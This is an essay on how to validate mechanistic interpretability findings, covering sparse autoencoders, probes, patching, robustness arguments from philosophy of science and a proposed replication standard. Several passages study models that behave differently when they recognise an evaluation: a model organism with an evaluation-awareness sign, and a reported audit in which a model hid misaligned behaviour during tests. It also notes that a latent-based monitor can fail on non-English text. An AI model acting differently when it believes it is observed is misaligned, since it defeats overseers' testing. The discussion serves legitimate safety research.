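How often the sign appears depends strongly on what the model is told about being evaluated. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, it appeared in 5.0% of answers normally and in 94.3% when the system prompt described the conversation as an evaluation. When the prompt said it was not an evaluation, the rate was below 1% on every dataset tested. Without such hints, the sign depends mostly on whether the question is formatted like a test. Its correlation with the original model's remarks about test questions is 0.42, and its correlation with that model's remarks about the purpose of a request is −0.09.

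Donnelly and colleagues used the sign as a label to compare three kinds of instrument, all of which they built on the original model. They tested ten linear probes. The Jacobian Lens turns an activation into scores for words in the vocabulary, and the researchers added up the scores of words related to evaluation in 22 different ways. An Activation Oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the model that answers questions about an activation inserted into it. The table gives the AUC of the best version of each for predicting the sign just before the model starts to reason:

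| Prompts | Linear probe | Jacobian Lens | Activation Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (user conversations) | 0.794 | 0.821 | 0.562 |
| BBH (reasoning questions) | 0.850 | 0.777 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.512 | 0.657 | 0.702 |
| Triggers | 0.527 | 0.516 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.661 | 0.717 | 0.632 |

None of the instruments is reliable, and choosing the best version after seeing the scores makes these medians somewhat optimistic. The BBH scores are especially weak evidence because whether a BBH prompt begins with "Answer" or "Make" predicts the sign with an AUC of 0.973, better than any of the instruments. The instruments may therefore have detected little more than the wording.

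The activations may still contain the information despite the low scores. Fine-tuning may have moved it to directions that instruments built on the original model miss, and training a probe on the signs would help to test this. One of the poor probes also worked well for steering. Its AUC on the Triggers prompts was 0.443, but pushing activations along its direction raised the rate of the sign from 4.8% to 45.7%, and pushing the other way reduced it to zero. A direction can evidently influence the behaviour without predicting when it will normally occur.

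### Do the results carry over to ordinary models?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the best reason to think that results on synthetic activations carry over to real models. Their synthetic activations satisfy the linear representation hypothesis by construction, so they argue that an SAE that fails on them is unlikely to work on a real model. Their benchmark also reproduces several known problems with SAEs trained on language models, including SAEs that reconstruct activations well even though their latents match features poorly.

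This argument works for failures if the synthetic test is easier than the real one in every way that matters. Korznikov and colleagues' test may not meet that condition, because it has one active feature for every five dimensions, while their Gemma SAEs used one active latent for every 14. Crowding makes features harder to separate, so an SAE type that fails the synthetic test could do better on Gemma.

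Successes on models with known answers are less likely to carry over to real models. If TopK SAEs recovered 99.9% of a real model's features, two training runs would agree almost completely, but only about half to two thirds of the latents in Gerasimov and colleagues' TopK SAEs were stable across runs. Korznikov and colleagues also doubt that TopK's advantage is general, because frozen TopK baselines score nearly as well as trained TopK SAEs on real activations. This is weak support, since they argue that the metrics used cannot show whether an SAE has found the right features.

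Model organisms provide the strongest case against assuming that results carry over to other models. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) covers 33 organisms with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Comparing their activations with the base model's, even on unrelated text, revealed the purpose of the fine-tuning. These traces were much stronger than those of ordinary chat training, so a method that finds them may still miss a property acquired through ordinary training. The researchers recommend mixing in as much unrelated training data as possible. According to *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), how well interpretability methods work on an organism depends strongly on how it was trained, so a ranking of instruments on one organism may not hold on another.

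A failure on an easy model organism is more informative, and Donnelly and colleagues' organism is easy in that it relies on obvious cues. But their training also suppressed the model's explicit reasoning about evaluation, which could have changed the activations that the instruments measure. The same instruments might do better on a model without this training.

A better test would make the artificial model gradually more like an ordinary one. The Sparse Transformer study offers a possible starting point. It trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse layer of 8,192, and each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the original ones, much like the polysemantic neurons of ordinary models. Training SAEs and transcoders on this dense layer would show whether they can still find the original units, and repeating this with progressively smaller layers would show the size at which each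 instrument begins to fail.

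## When agreement between instruments counts as evidence

An ordinary model has no planted features to check an instrument against, so researchers often use a second instrument and treat agreement between the two as a sign that a finding is real. This agreement is weaker evidence if both instruments could have made the same mistake.

### The argument from coincidence

Philosophers of science call a result robust if scientists can reach it by several independent methods. Wimsatt's *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981) describes this as using multiple means to "triangulate" on a phenomenon, and traces the idea to Aristotle. Corfield's *Mathematical Robustness* (2008) quotes Wimsatt's definition of robust things as those accessible "in a variety of independent ways". Avogadro's number, the number of particles in a standard amount of a substance, is a well-known example. According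 to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Biology*, Jean Perrin counted thirteen independent methods that gave the same value, and the philosopher Wesley Salmon thought this agreement strongly justified belief in atoms.

Hacking's 1983 chapter *Microscopes* gives a smaller example. Electron microscopes show dots (dense bodies) in blood platelets. Hacking's teacher, Richard Skaer, expected to prove that the microscope had produced them. The test used slices of platelets on a tiny metal grid with a letter in each square, so that the same spot could be found under a fluorescence microscope. The dots had exactly the same arrangement in both images. One microscope sends electrons through the sample and the other records light that the sample re-emits, so it would be a "preposterous coincidence" if both produced the same false pattern. Hacking considers this an excellent but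 not conclusive reason to believe the dots are real.

The agreement is convincing partly because it is specific. If both images had shown only some dots in the platelets, a flaw in each microscope could have explained the match. The grid also serves as a positive control. Its makers draw it at a large scale and shrink it photographically, so a microscopist knows which letters should appear.

### The mesosome

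From about 1960 to 1983, biologists believed that bacteria contain a membrane-bound structure called the mesosome. Only electron microscopes could show it, and the cells had to be heavily prepared first. Technicians fixed the cells with chemicals, usually osmium tetroxide, and then either embedded them in resin and sliced them or froze them quickly and fractured them. Mesosomes appeared under a variety of conditions, but more and more studies failed to find them. Experiments then showed that the fixatives damage membranes, and by the mid-1980s microbiologists had concluded that the preparation produced the mesosomes.

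Nicolas Rasmussen saw the mesosome as a case where robustness fails, because images from a variety of techniques had supported its existence for 15 years (recounted in Culp 1994, *Defending Robustness*). Culp replies that the more robust body of evidence eventually counted against the mesosome, and that microscopists were right to rely on that evidence. Hudson (1999), in *Mesosomes*, rejects both Culp's history and the principle that scientists should rely on robustness. In Hudson's view, scientists trust a result when they have reason to think the process that produced it is reliable, and in this case they found that the process was unreliable.

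Culp's account is hard to check because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody has found a way to measure how robust a body of evidence is. Hudson's account fits the decisive experiments better, but independence still matters. Slicing and fracturing look like different methods, but if both follow chemical fixation, they share the step that caused the error.

Repeating the same procedure would not have revealed that the mesosome was an artifact, because the images were replicable. Similarly, rerunning an SAE would not reveal a problem if it absorbed "begins with S" into "snake" every time. Researchers identified the mesosome as an artifact by varying the suspected cause, much as Minder and colleagues did when they changed only a crosscoder's sparsity rule.

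### How much a second positive result adds

A calculation with invented figures shows how much independence matters. Suppose a finding has a 0.30 probability of being true before any test, and each instrument reports it with probability 0.9 if it is true and 0.3 if it is false. By Bayes' rule, one positive result raises the probability to

$$\frac{0.30 \times 0.9}{0.30 \times 0.9 + 0.70 \times 0.3} = \frac{0.27}{0.48} \approx 0.56.$$

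If the instruments' errors are independent, a second positive result raises it to

$$\frac{0.27 \times 0.9}{0.27 \times 0.9 + 0.21 \times 0.3} = \frac{0.243}{0.306} \approx 0.79.$$

Now suppose the instruments share a flaw. Once the first has reported the finding, the second also reports it with probability 0.95 if it is true and 0.8 if it is false. Two positive results then give only

$$\frac{0.27 \times 0.95}{0.27 \times 0.95 + 0.21 \times 0.8} = \frac{0.2565}{0.4245} \approx 0.60.$$

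The instruments agree more often than before, but their agreement is weaker evidence because the ratio between the two probabilities falls from 3 (0.9/0.3) to about 1.2 (0.95/0.8). Even if four more instruments of this kind, each with the same ratio, confirmed the first result, the probability would reach only 0.72.

Disagreement between similar instruments is more informative than agreement. If the second instrument does not reproduce the finding, the probability that the finding is true falls from 0.56 to 0.24 when the two share the flaw, and to 0.16 when they are independent. Testing with a new seed is therefore useful mainly because it can provide evidence against a finding.

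Reducing false positives can help as much as adding an instrument. If a null baseline cut the first instrument's false-positive rate from 0.3 to 0.1 without making it miss more true findings, one positive result would give a 0.79 probability that the claim is true. A researcher could estimate the overlap in errors by running both instruments on models with known answers and counting how often both are wrong.

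### What the instruments share

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two kinds of independence between methods. They can use different physical processes, as the two microscopes did, or rely on different theoretical assumptions. The second kind matters more in interpretability, because every instrument starts from the same network and can read its activations almost exactly.

| Possible source of a shared error | SAE | Transcoder | Linear probe | Patching a whole component |
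|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | Yes | Yes | Yes, with labels | No |
| Assumption that features are directions | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sparsity objective | Yes | Yes | Usually not | No |
| Automated explanations | Usually | Usually | No | No |
| Researcher's choice of prompts | When testing latents | When testing latents | Yes | Yes |

An SAE and a transcoder trained on the same text share every row of the table and differ mainly in what they reconstruct, so their agreement is weak evidence against absorption or against the possibility that a latent merely reflects a common phrase. Agreement with a probe on the raw activations is stronger evidence, but the probe still fits a single direction. Patching a whole component has the least in common with a dictionary, so these two are probably the most independent pair in the table, as long as the patch uses prompts that weren't used to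 choose the latent.

This independence is easy to lose, for example by steering with the SAE's own latent or patching along the probe's direction. A $k$-sparse probe on the SAE's latents also depends on the SAE.

The weights are another source of evidence, and reading them requires no prompts. *The Mechanistic Interpretability Lens*, part of an online guide to validity, gives a worked example with the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. One method searches for weights that resemble those of the name mover heads, and the other uses patching. The resulting circuits have a Jaccard similarity (shared components divided by all components in either) of 0.61, compared with about 0.10 for two random sets of 26 of the model's 144 heads. However, Wang and colleagues had identified the name movers partly by patching, so the search through the weights began from a patching result. The agreement would be better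 evidence if that search had used no known heads.

Researchers also need to decide what counts as agreement. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) lists five ways circuits in two models can correspond: in function, position, when they form during training, how they relate to other components, and geometry. In Trott's test on Pythia models, heads that attend to the previous token formed at similar times under different seeds, but their positions were less consistent. Similarly, instruments applied to one model can identify the same heads as important but support different conclusions about what those heads do. Researchers who choose the criterion after seeing the results will nearly always find some form of agreement.

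### Agreement about the wrong property

Even two instruments with little in common can agree because both detect a correlate of the property in question. In 1959, Campbell and Fiske proposed checking for this in psychology by measuring several concepts, each by several methods, and comparing all the correlations. The correlations test for two kinds of validity. A measure has convergent validity if it correlates strongly with other measures of the same concept, and discriminant validity if it correlates less strongly with measures of different concepts (Desai, Truong and colleagues, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, 2026).

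The probe and the SAE latent that seemed to recognise ChatGPT's writing, but mainly detected punctuation, show why both standards matter. Suppose a researcher also builds a probe and finds a latent for "ends in a full stop", then scores the same texts with all four. The correlations might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Authorship, probe | Authorship, latent | Full stop, probe | Full stop, latent |
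|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorship, probe | 1 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Authorship, latent | 0.70 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Full stop, probe | 0.80 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Full stop, latent | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1 |

The two authorship scores fail the discriminant test because both correlate more strongly with the full-stop scores than with each other, even though their correlation of 0.70 looks like good convergence. The table also shows a small method effect, since scores for different concepts correlate slightly more when they come from the same instrument (0.80) than when they come from different ones (0.75).

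The check requires texts that have one property but not the other, such as ChatGPT answers without a final full stop. If every AI text ended in a full stop and no human text did, every correlation in the table would be 1 even with perfect instruments.

Desai and colleagues applied these ideas to 56 AI benchmarks, comparing how they ranked 53 models. In some cases, benchmarks with the same format agreed more closely than benchmarks for the same concept. BBQ-accuracy, which is meant to measure social bias, ranked models more like reasoning benchmarks than like other bias benchmarks. These benchmarks test behaviour rather than activations, but interpretability instruments could show the same pattern. For example, two latents for unrelated concepts might correlate because both fire more in longer texts.

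Low correlations are harder to interpret. Desai and colleagues note that two reasoning benchmarks may correlate weakly because one is faulty, or because they are based on different but valid definitions of reasoning.

### Instruments that measure different quantities

Two instruments can also disagree because they answer different questions. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, recommend stating the estimand, the quantity that would answer the question if a researcher could compute it exactly. For a probe $g$ that reads concept $c$ from activation $h$, and for a patch that replaces $h$ with $\tilde h$, the estimands are roughly

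$$\text{probe: } P\left(g(h) = c\right), \qquad \text{patch: } \mathbb{E}\left[m(\text{run with } \tilde h) - m(\text{normal run})\right],$$

where $m$ is some measure of the output, such as a logit difference. Neither quantity determines the other. A linear probe can read parts of speech from BERT with more than 97% accuracy, but Joshi and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing the information that such probes use barely affected BERT's predictions. Both results can be correct.

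Two interventions can also give different results because they measure different things. Hu and colleagues describe experiments on a zebra finch brain region involved in song. Suddenly silencing the region disrupts singing at once, but the bird recovers after a permanent lesion. The sudden change also disturbs downstream circuits. Silencing therefore measures the immediate effect of losing the region, while the lesion tests whether the bird can eventually sing without it.

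Even the right kind of evidence may fit several explanations. Joshi and colleagues call such a set of explanations an equivalence class, and illustrate it with two iron filings, one of them magnetised. No amount of looking or weighing will tell the filings apart, but a magnet will. Retraining an SAE with the same objective is like weighing the filings again. Joshi and colleagues also treat consistency between methods as a separate question from whether any method finds the true features, and probably an easier one.

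Researchers often describe results in stronger terms than their methods support. Joshi and colleagues sorted 186 claims from 50 papers into three levels: associations, effects of interventions, and counterfactuals about a particular input. The wording of 53.5% of the claims could suggest a higher level than the method reached. The share was 47% after excluding cases that depended only on conventional phrases, such as "the circuit". Language models did most of the classification and agreed only moderately on the level of the wording, so these figures are rough.

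Some of these gaps may matter less for neural networks than in medicine, because a researcher can run the same prompt with and without a patch, while a doctor can't both treat and not treat the same patient. Joshi and colleagues reply that a counterfactual also requires deciding which other variables to hold fixed. That decision can change the answer, as it did in the two measurements of interactions in the IOI circuit.

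### The assumptions behind a causal claim

Identification assumptions are the conditions under which a measurement supports a particular causal claim. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, list assumptions that common kinds of evidence leave untested:

| Evidence | Untested assumptions |
|---|---|
| A patch changes the output | The patch works through the path that the model normally uses, and the circuit includes all relevant paths |
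| Steering with an SAE latent changes behaviour | The dictionary matches the model's own units, and the latent cannot be divided further |
| Ablating what a probe found has an effect, or has none | The concept has a specific location, and the ablation removed all of it |
| Distributed alignment search matches a proposed algorithm | The search found a real correspondence and did not create one |

The last assumption can fail badly. *The Mechanistic Interpretability Lens* cites a study in which an alignment search that allowed arbitrarily nonlinear mappings scored almost perfectly on networks with random weights.

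Lin and Liu examined ten well-known papers and found none with a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some of them. Five treated a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without separating the two, and three did so in part. Only two separated them clearly, and both were mainly critiques of existing methods. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately and one person classified them, so the audit shows that the omission occurs in prominent work but not how common it is. A larger check of 30 papers adds little, because the two coders read only titles, abstracts and basic details, so they could not tell whether the main text had such a section.

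Listing the assumptions also helps the researcher choose a second instrument, since the best choice does not rely on the assumption in doubt. This is why patching the whole component is a good check on a patch along one direction. If an ablation has no effect, the researcher can train a new probe on the ablated activations. If that probe can still decode the property, the ablation did not remove all of it, so the lack of an effect is weak evidence that the model does not use the property.

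## A replication standard for mechanistic claims

A researcher rechecking a finding needs a suitable second instrument. They also need to know how often the first instrument reproduces its own result, and what results both instruments give when there is no effect. The seven steps below cover these points. Most of the steps come from published work, but the combination is new and not an established standard.

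1. State the kind of claim, the quantity to estimate and the result that would refute it.
2. Retrain the dictionary with new seeds, widths, sparsity levels and architectures, or swap in another one.
3. Look for the finding at three levels: the latent, its direction and the subspace around it.
4. Run at least one test that needs no dictionary.
5. Run a null baseline that matches the claim.
6. Run a positive control with an effect no larger than the claimed one.
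7. Fix the selection rules and thresholds before looking at the results, and report absolute effects.

### A claim that can fail

For step 1, Lamsiyah and colleagues grade evidence about SAE latents by the kind of claim. If the claim is a description, such as "fires on legal citations", a few of the examples that activate the latent most strongly are weak evidence. Correct predictions on unseen text are moderate evidence, and the evidence is stronger if the description also distinguishes the latent from similar ones. If the claim is about mechanism, an intervention with the predicted effect is only moderate evidence, because reconstruction error or another pathway could have produced the effect.

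*Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) applies similar caution to attention heads. A head can matter for the answer, carry readable information, and restore the behaviour when its ablation is undone, but these findings don't establish the head's role. The paper calls for matched interventions before assigning the head a meaning.

The result that would refute a claim should be stated as a number. "Latent 6510 represents the letter S" is compatible with almost any experimental result, while "ablating latent 6510 lowers the logit difference by at least 0.5 on new words" can be refuted by measurement. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues that a claim that misses a threshold set in advance "cannot be silently re-scoped to a weaker form".

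### What new seeds buy

Suppose a latent has a probability $p$ of reappearing in any one retrained dictionary. As Gerasimov and colleagues note, the number of reappearances follows a binomial distribution if the seeds are independent. The chance that the latent reappears in all $N$ runs is therefore $p^N$. The one-sided 95% lower bound on $p$ is the value at which this chance is 5%:

$$p_{\text{low}} = 0.05^{1/N}$$

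| Retrained dictionaries | Lower bound if the latent reappears in all | Lower bound if it is missing from one | Upper bound if it reappears in none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.26 |
| 20 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.14 |

Five reappearances out of five are good evidence only that the latent returns more than about half the time. Equally good evidence that it returns more than 95% of the time, the threshold Gerasimov and colleagues use for calling a latent stable, would take 59 reappearances out of 59.

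These bounds apply to a latent that the researcher chose before retraining. If 1,000 latents each have a reappearance rate of 0.5, about 31 of them will reappear in all five runs by chance. A researcher who selects those 31 afterwards and gives each a lower bound of 0.55 will be wrong about all of them. With 20 runs, even one of the 1,000 latents would almost never reappear in every run by chance.

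The bounds also cover only what changed between the runs. New seeds should come with a new order of the training data, because Li found that changing the order alone disrupts attribution graphs nearly as much as changing the seed. Width and sparsity need separate runs. With ten runs, a reasonable split is five with new seeds and one each with a smaller width, a larger width, lower sparsity, higher sparsity and a different sparsity rule. The last five don't belong in the binomial calculation, since each tests a different change.

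Replications can sometimes use public dictionaries instead of training new ones. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, measured how many latents two texts share when they have the same meaning but differ in language, script and wording. In Gemma 3 27B, an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase shared 39% of their combined active latents on average, compared with 13% for unrelated sentences. Karne found the same pattern with public dictionaries for two smaller Gemma models and Llama 3.1 8B, and with dictionaries of other widths and sparsity levels for the 27B model.

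### Latent, direction and subspace

A latent fully recurs if another dictionary has a latent that points in the same direction and fires on the same inputs. Direction often predicts firing well in TopK dictionaries. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared the activations of stable latents with those of their matches in SAEs trained from other seeds. The median correlation was 0.90 for the best match by direction and at most 0.03 for the second best. But Peng and colleagues lost a noticeable share of their matches when they also required similar activations, so both are worth checking.

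The weaker requirement is that only the direction recurs, as it can when a latent splits.

At the level of the subspace, the original direction $d$ only has to lie close to the span of a few latents in the other dictionary. A simple score is the share of its squared length that they capture,

$$s = \frac{\lVert P d \rVert^2}{\lVert d \rVert^2},$$

where $P$ projects onto the span of, say, the three best-fitting latents. The number of latents has to stay small. The directions of 16,384 latents normally span all 768 dimensions of GPT-2's residual stream, so without a limit every direction would score 1, including random ones. Even with a limit, the score needs comparison with random directions.

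If a finding recurs only in the subspace, the researcher should restate it as a claim about the subspace.

### Tests outside the dictionary

For step 4, the best choice is usually to patch a whole component on new prompts, with the precautions from Kadu and colleagues' checklist.

The null baseline in step 5 has to match the claim, and beating it is not enough to establish the claim. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) trained TopK SAEs on two Pythia models and linked each latent to the next token that was most over-represented when it fired. A latent passed if that token was more than four times as common as usual. All 16 null latents, including random directions and latents with scrambled coordinates, failed.

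The study then removed latents that had passed and checked whether the model became worse specifically at predicting the linked token. This happened for 45% of 405 latents, compared with 0.5% of controls with similar activity. The association was therefore informative, but more than half of the latents that passed had no causal support. The share with support ranged from 24% at layer 4 of Pythia-160M to 58% at layer 16 of Pythia-410M. Some latents may have failed because the ablation test is less sensitive at some layers, which is a reason to run a positive control as well.

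*Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) gives an example of a test that could not have detected the effect. The test scored how far a direction lies inside a three-dimensional subspace for moral content in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. At the token where the model settles whether to refuse a request, held-out moral directions scored 0.40 to 0.47, below the 95th percentile of 0.557 for random directions with the same covariance as the activations. A low score for the refusal direction at that token would therefore not be evidence that refusal is separate from morality.

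This happens because the activations at this token vary in only about 15 effective dimensions. A three-dimensional subspace captures about a fifth of a random direction's squared length there, so a typical score is $\sqrt{3/14.7}$, or 0.45, whatever the direction represents. At tokens inside the request, the activations vary in many more dimensions, so the problem does not arise.

The size of the planted effect matters too. *SeqMaestro* (2026), which applies interpretable machine learning to nucleotide sequences, runs its analysis on labels with a planted signal. It treats a null result as informative only if the analysis recovers a planted effect of comparable size. *Excess Separability* (2026) looks in the residual stream for signs that a model trained on a benchmark's questions. Its method detected about 80% of planted effects at size 1.5 on its scale and all of them at size 3, but was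 unreliable below about 1. A null result from such a method should be reported with the effect size below which the method is unreliable.

Reblitz-Richardson recommends calculating statistical power before running the experiment. If effects vary between prompts with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, an average over $n$ independent prompts has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about

$$\frac{2.5\,\sigma}{\sqrt n}$$

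in a one-sided test at the 5% level. With a standard deviation of 2 logits, 100 prompts are enough for an effect of 0.5 logits, but an effect of 0.25 takes 400.

### Rules fixed beforehand

Step 7 matters because researchers have many reasonable options. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) searched for the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small under 15,840 combinations of settings, such as the search method, the ablation and the metric. Every option came from a published implementation. Of these combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit, and a fixed rule turned each circuit into a statement about its size and position in the network.

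Two randomly chosen combinations led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41.1%) was that the behaviour is in the early layers, and the next most common (28.5%) was that it is in the late layers. Using the same metric throughout reduced the disagreement to 59.4%. Fixing the random seed, which here determined the choice of prompts, made almost no difference.

Mahale's figure weights every published option equally. A positive control might exclude some of them, and the remaining analyses could agree more. The study also covers only one model and one task. But it shows that a researcher who tries several settings and reports only one could support either location.

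Registering the plan in advance limits this freedom. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026) registered its main predictions and its interventions on the language model Mamba-2, and labelled later analyses as post hoc. It also repeated the main tests on a second dataset. A result about newlines did not hold there, so the paper now treats it as specific to the first dataset.

Screening a whole dictionary also requires a limit on false positives. If none of 16,384 latents had an effect, testing each at the 5% level would still produce about 819 false positives. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) uses knockoffs, artificial copies that have the same correlations as the real latents but no link of their own to the label. A latent counts as a discovery only if it clearly outperforms its copy. With a target of at most 10% false discoveries, the study finds 129 latents. This kind of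 test supports the claim that the latents are associated with the label, but testing whether the model uses them still requires an intervention.

Absolute effects belong next to any ratio, since even Jacopin's 33,860-fold increase left the word less than 1% likely.

### From results to verdicts

| Retraining and resizing | Test without a dictionary | Controls | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent recurs across seeds and settings | Confirms the effect | Pass | Model fact, and the latent is a good candidate for the model's own unit |
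| Latent changes but the subspace recurs | Confirms the effect | Pass | Model fact about the subspace; the latents are equivalent descriptions if they predict the same interventions |
| Neither recurs | Confirms the effect | Pass | Model fact about the property, which this kind of dictionary captures unreliably |
| Latent recurs across seeds but disappears under another objective | Contradicts the finding | Pass | Instrument artifact |
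| Latent recurs | Finds no effect | Pass | No support for use above the detection floor, unless backup components hide the effect; the information may still be present |
| Latent recurs | Not run | Pass | Undecided between a model fact and an artifact common to all runs |
| Any result | Finds no effect | Positive control fails | Undecided |
| Any result | Any result | Null baseline does equally well | Undecided, since the result would look the same without the effect |

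When two dictionaries disagree, a researcher should accept neither account until an experiment on the original model distinguishes between them. A majority vote among dictionaries is a poor substitute, because dictionaries trained with the same objective tend to have the same errors. The best experiment is an intervention, applied at the same tokens, for which the two dictionaries predict different results, such as deleting the S latent's direction on "snake".

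If only one dictionary predicts the result correctly, the researcher should believe that one on this point. If both predict correctly on every intervention tried, they are equivalent as far as anyone can tell, and the researcher can use the more convenient one. If the experiment is impossible, the question is undecided, and the researcher should report only what the dictionaries have in common, which is often a subspace.

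When only one of the two dictionaries has a latent for a property, the positive finding deserves more weight, provided it beats its null baseline. The other dictionary can miss a feature that the model has because of absorption, splitting or a score just below the activity cutoff.

### An invented example

Suppose latent 3107 in a TopK SAE on layer 8 of a 24-layer model fires on words such as "tomorrow" and "soon". Its automatic label is "future time", and a researcher suspects the model uses it to choose between "will" and "did". The numbers in this example are invented.

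The researcher writes pairs of prompts that differ only in the time word, such as "Tomorrow the team" and "Yesterday the team". The metric is the logit of "will" minus the logit of "did". It averages 2.4 after future words and −1.6 after past words, a gap of 4.0. Before testing, the researcher writes down two claims and what would count against them:

- **Use:** the model uses information about future time at the time word in layer 8. This fails if patching the activation there moves the metric by less than 0.4.
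- **Unit:** latent 3107 is the model's unit for future time. This fails if its direction has less than half the effect of the whole activation, or if the lower bound on its reappearance rate is below 0.5.

The researcher then retrains the dictionary ten times with new seeds and data orders. The latent reappears in six runs, which gives a lower bound of 0.30 on its rate of reappearance. A dictionary twice as wide has two latents in its place, one for named days and one for vaguer words such as "soon". But in all ten retrained dictionaries, the three best-fitting latents capture at least 91% of the squared length of the original direction, compared with 7% for random directions.

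Next, the researcher patches activations from future prompts into past prompts, using 200 new pairs. The last column is based only on the average logit difference between "will" and "did".

| Patched at the time word | Change in metric | Share of the gap | Probability of "will" over "did" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0% | 17% |
| Latent 3107's direction | +1.1 | 28% | 38% |
| Three-dimensional subspace | +2.4 | 60% | 69% |
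| Whole activation | +2.8 | 70% | 77% |
| Whole activation from another past word | +0.1 | 3% | 18% |

The last row controls for other differences between the words. As a null baseline, the researcher patches random directions and random three-dimensional subspaces with edits of the same size, and 95% of these patches move the metric by less than 0.3. For the positive control, the researcher patches the difference between "dog" and "dogs", which is known to affect the choice between "is" and "are", and scales it down until the true effect is 0.4 logits. The procedure detects this effect in 46 of 50 samples.

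The use claim passes, but the unit claim fails both criteria. Patching the matching subspaces from the ten retrained dictionaries moves the metric by 2.2 to 2.5, so the dictionaries lead to nearly the same prediction even though their latents differ. The researcher can report that layer 8 represents future time in a subspace of about three dimensions, that the model uses this subspace to choose between "will" and "did", and that the different latents are equivalent descriptions of the subspace.

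The researcher might have published latent 3107 as the model's future-time feature if they had used only the first dictionary. They could also easily have dismissed the finding as an artifact if they had relied on the seed test alone, because the latent was missing from four of ten runs.

### With only one public dictionary

Researchers who cannot train dictionaries can still complete steps 1 and 4 to 7, since these steps need little more than running the model. They can partly replace retraining with an estimate of how stable a latent is.

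Lim and colleagues predict a latent's stability from six statistics computed from a single TopK dictionary: how often the latent fires, how strongly it fires, how much it contributes to the reconstruction, the length of its encoder vector, its encoder bias and its neighbor crowding. Crowding is the average cosine similarity between a latent's decoder direction and those of its ten nearest neighbors in the same dictionary. On Pythia-70M, the six statistics separated stable from unstable latents with an AUC of 0.869. Crowding alone reached 0.816, and firing frequency alone reached 0.610.

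Latents in crowded regions were more stable, which Lim and colleagues had not expected. False matches are unlikely to explain this, even though a latent in a crowded region has more directions nearby that could pass as a match. In the activation check, the matched latents fired on the same tokens, and their firing agreed most closely in the most crowded regions.

A classifier that Lim and colleagues trained on Pythia-70M also worked on Pythia-410M, with an AUC of 0.819. On GPT-2 small, it scored 0.772 after they rescaled the statistics to GPT-2's range, but 0.414, worse than chance, without rescaling. A researcher could therefore apply an existing classifier to a new TopK dictionary without training a second one.

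This method is useful for ranking latents by stability, but it can't certify that a particular latent is stable. In the main experiments, "stable" meant that a latent matched in both of two other runs, which gives a lower bound of only 0.22 on a single latent's match rate. The test also left out latents that matched in just one of the two runs, which are probably the hardest cases. With 256 active latents instead of 64, the AUC fell to 0.708, and nobody has yet shown that the method works for other sparsity rules.

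A second public dictionary is better still. Shi and colleagues point to Gemma Scope, which covers many layers, and to SAEBench, which released dictionaries trained under one protocol. Because the Gemma Scope dictionaries share a random seed, agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among independent runs. If no other dictionary is available, researchers should name the dictionary they used when they state the finding, as in "latent 3107 of this SAE fires on words about the future".

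### Cost, usefulness and rare features

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends reporting stability across seeds alongside reconstruction loss, but notes that combining several seeds takes more compute. Training ten new dictionaries takes about ten times as much compute as training one, which is a serious obstacle for large models. The simplest response is to start with the tests that need little compute. If a finding does no better than its null baseline, there is no reason to train new seeds. Claims about presence or use often don't need retraining, since a probe or a patch can test them directly. An organisation that publishes a dictionary could also train five seeds once, so that later users don't have to.

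A more basic objection is that a dictionary only has to be useful. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers should judge methods by their results on objective tasks, not by approximation error. The team spent much of 2024 on SAEs but later gave them lower priority. It still considers SAEs powerful for discovering things nobody thought to look for, but prefers a purpose-built dataset once the question is clear.

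The post's main example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour in tests because it recognised them as tests. Subtracting a steering vector for this awareness raised the rate of misaligned behaviour to about 8%. The vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better.

Steps 2 and 3 are unnecessary for this purpose, because it doesn't matter whether a direction is the model's own unit. But the post acknowledges that it is hard to tell whether such a change reflects evaluation awareness or a side effect of the intervention. One way to check is to compare the change with the effect of random vectors of the same length. The post also accepts a correct prediction about an intervention as a valid test of understanding, which is much the same as step 4.

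Usefulness can also depend on the instrument in ways that a single task doesn't reveal. Karne tested latents whose automatic labels describe a topic or meaning. These latents missed the same content up to four times as often in Serbian as in a reworded English sentence. They also missed it up to 1.35 times as often in Serbian written in Cyrillic as in the same text written in Latin script. A monitor built on such a latent could pass every English test and still fail on text in another language.

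The objection about rare features is the strongest, because unstable latents fire less often than stable ones and some, like Paulo and Belrose's court-citation latent, are clear and specific. Suppose a real feature has a 30% chance of appearing in any one dictionary. It will appear in all five retrained dictionaries only 0.2% of the time, but in at least one of them 83% of the time. Since matches almost never arise by chance, even one independent match is evidence that the latent is not just left over from random initialization, though it could still be an artifact of the training objective the dictionaries share.

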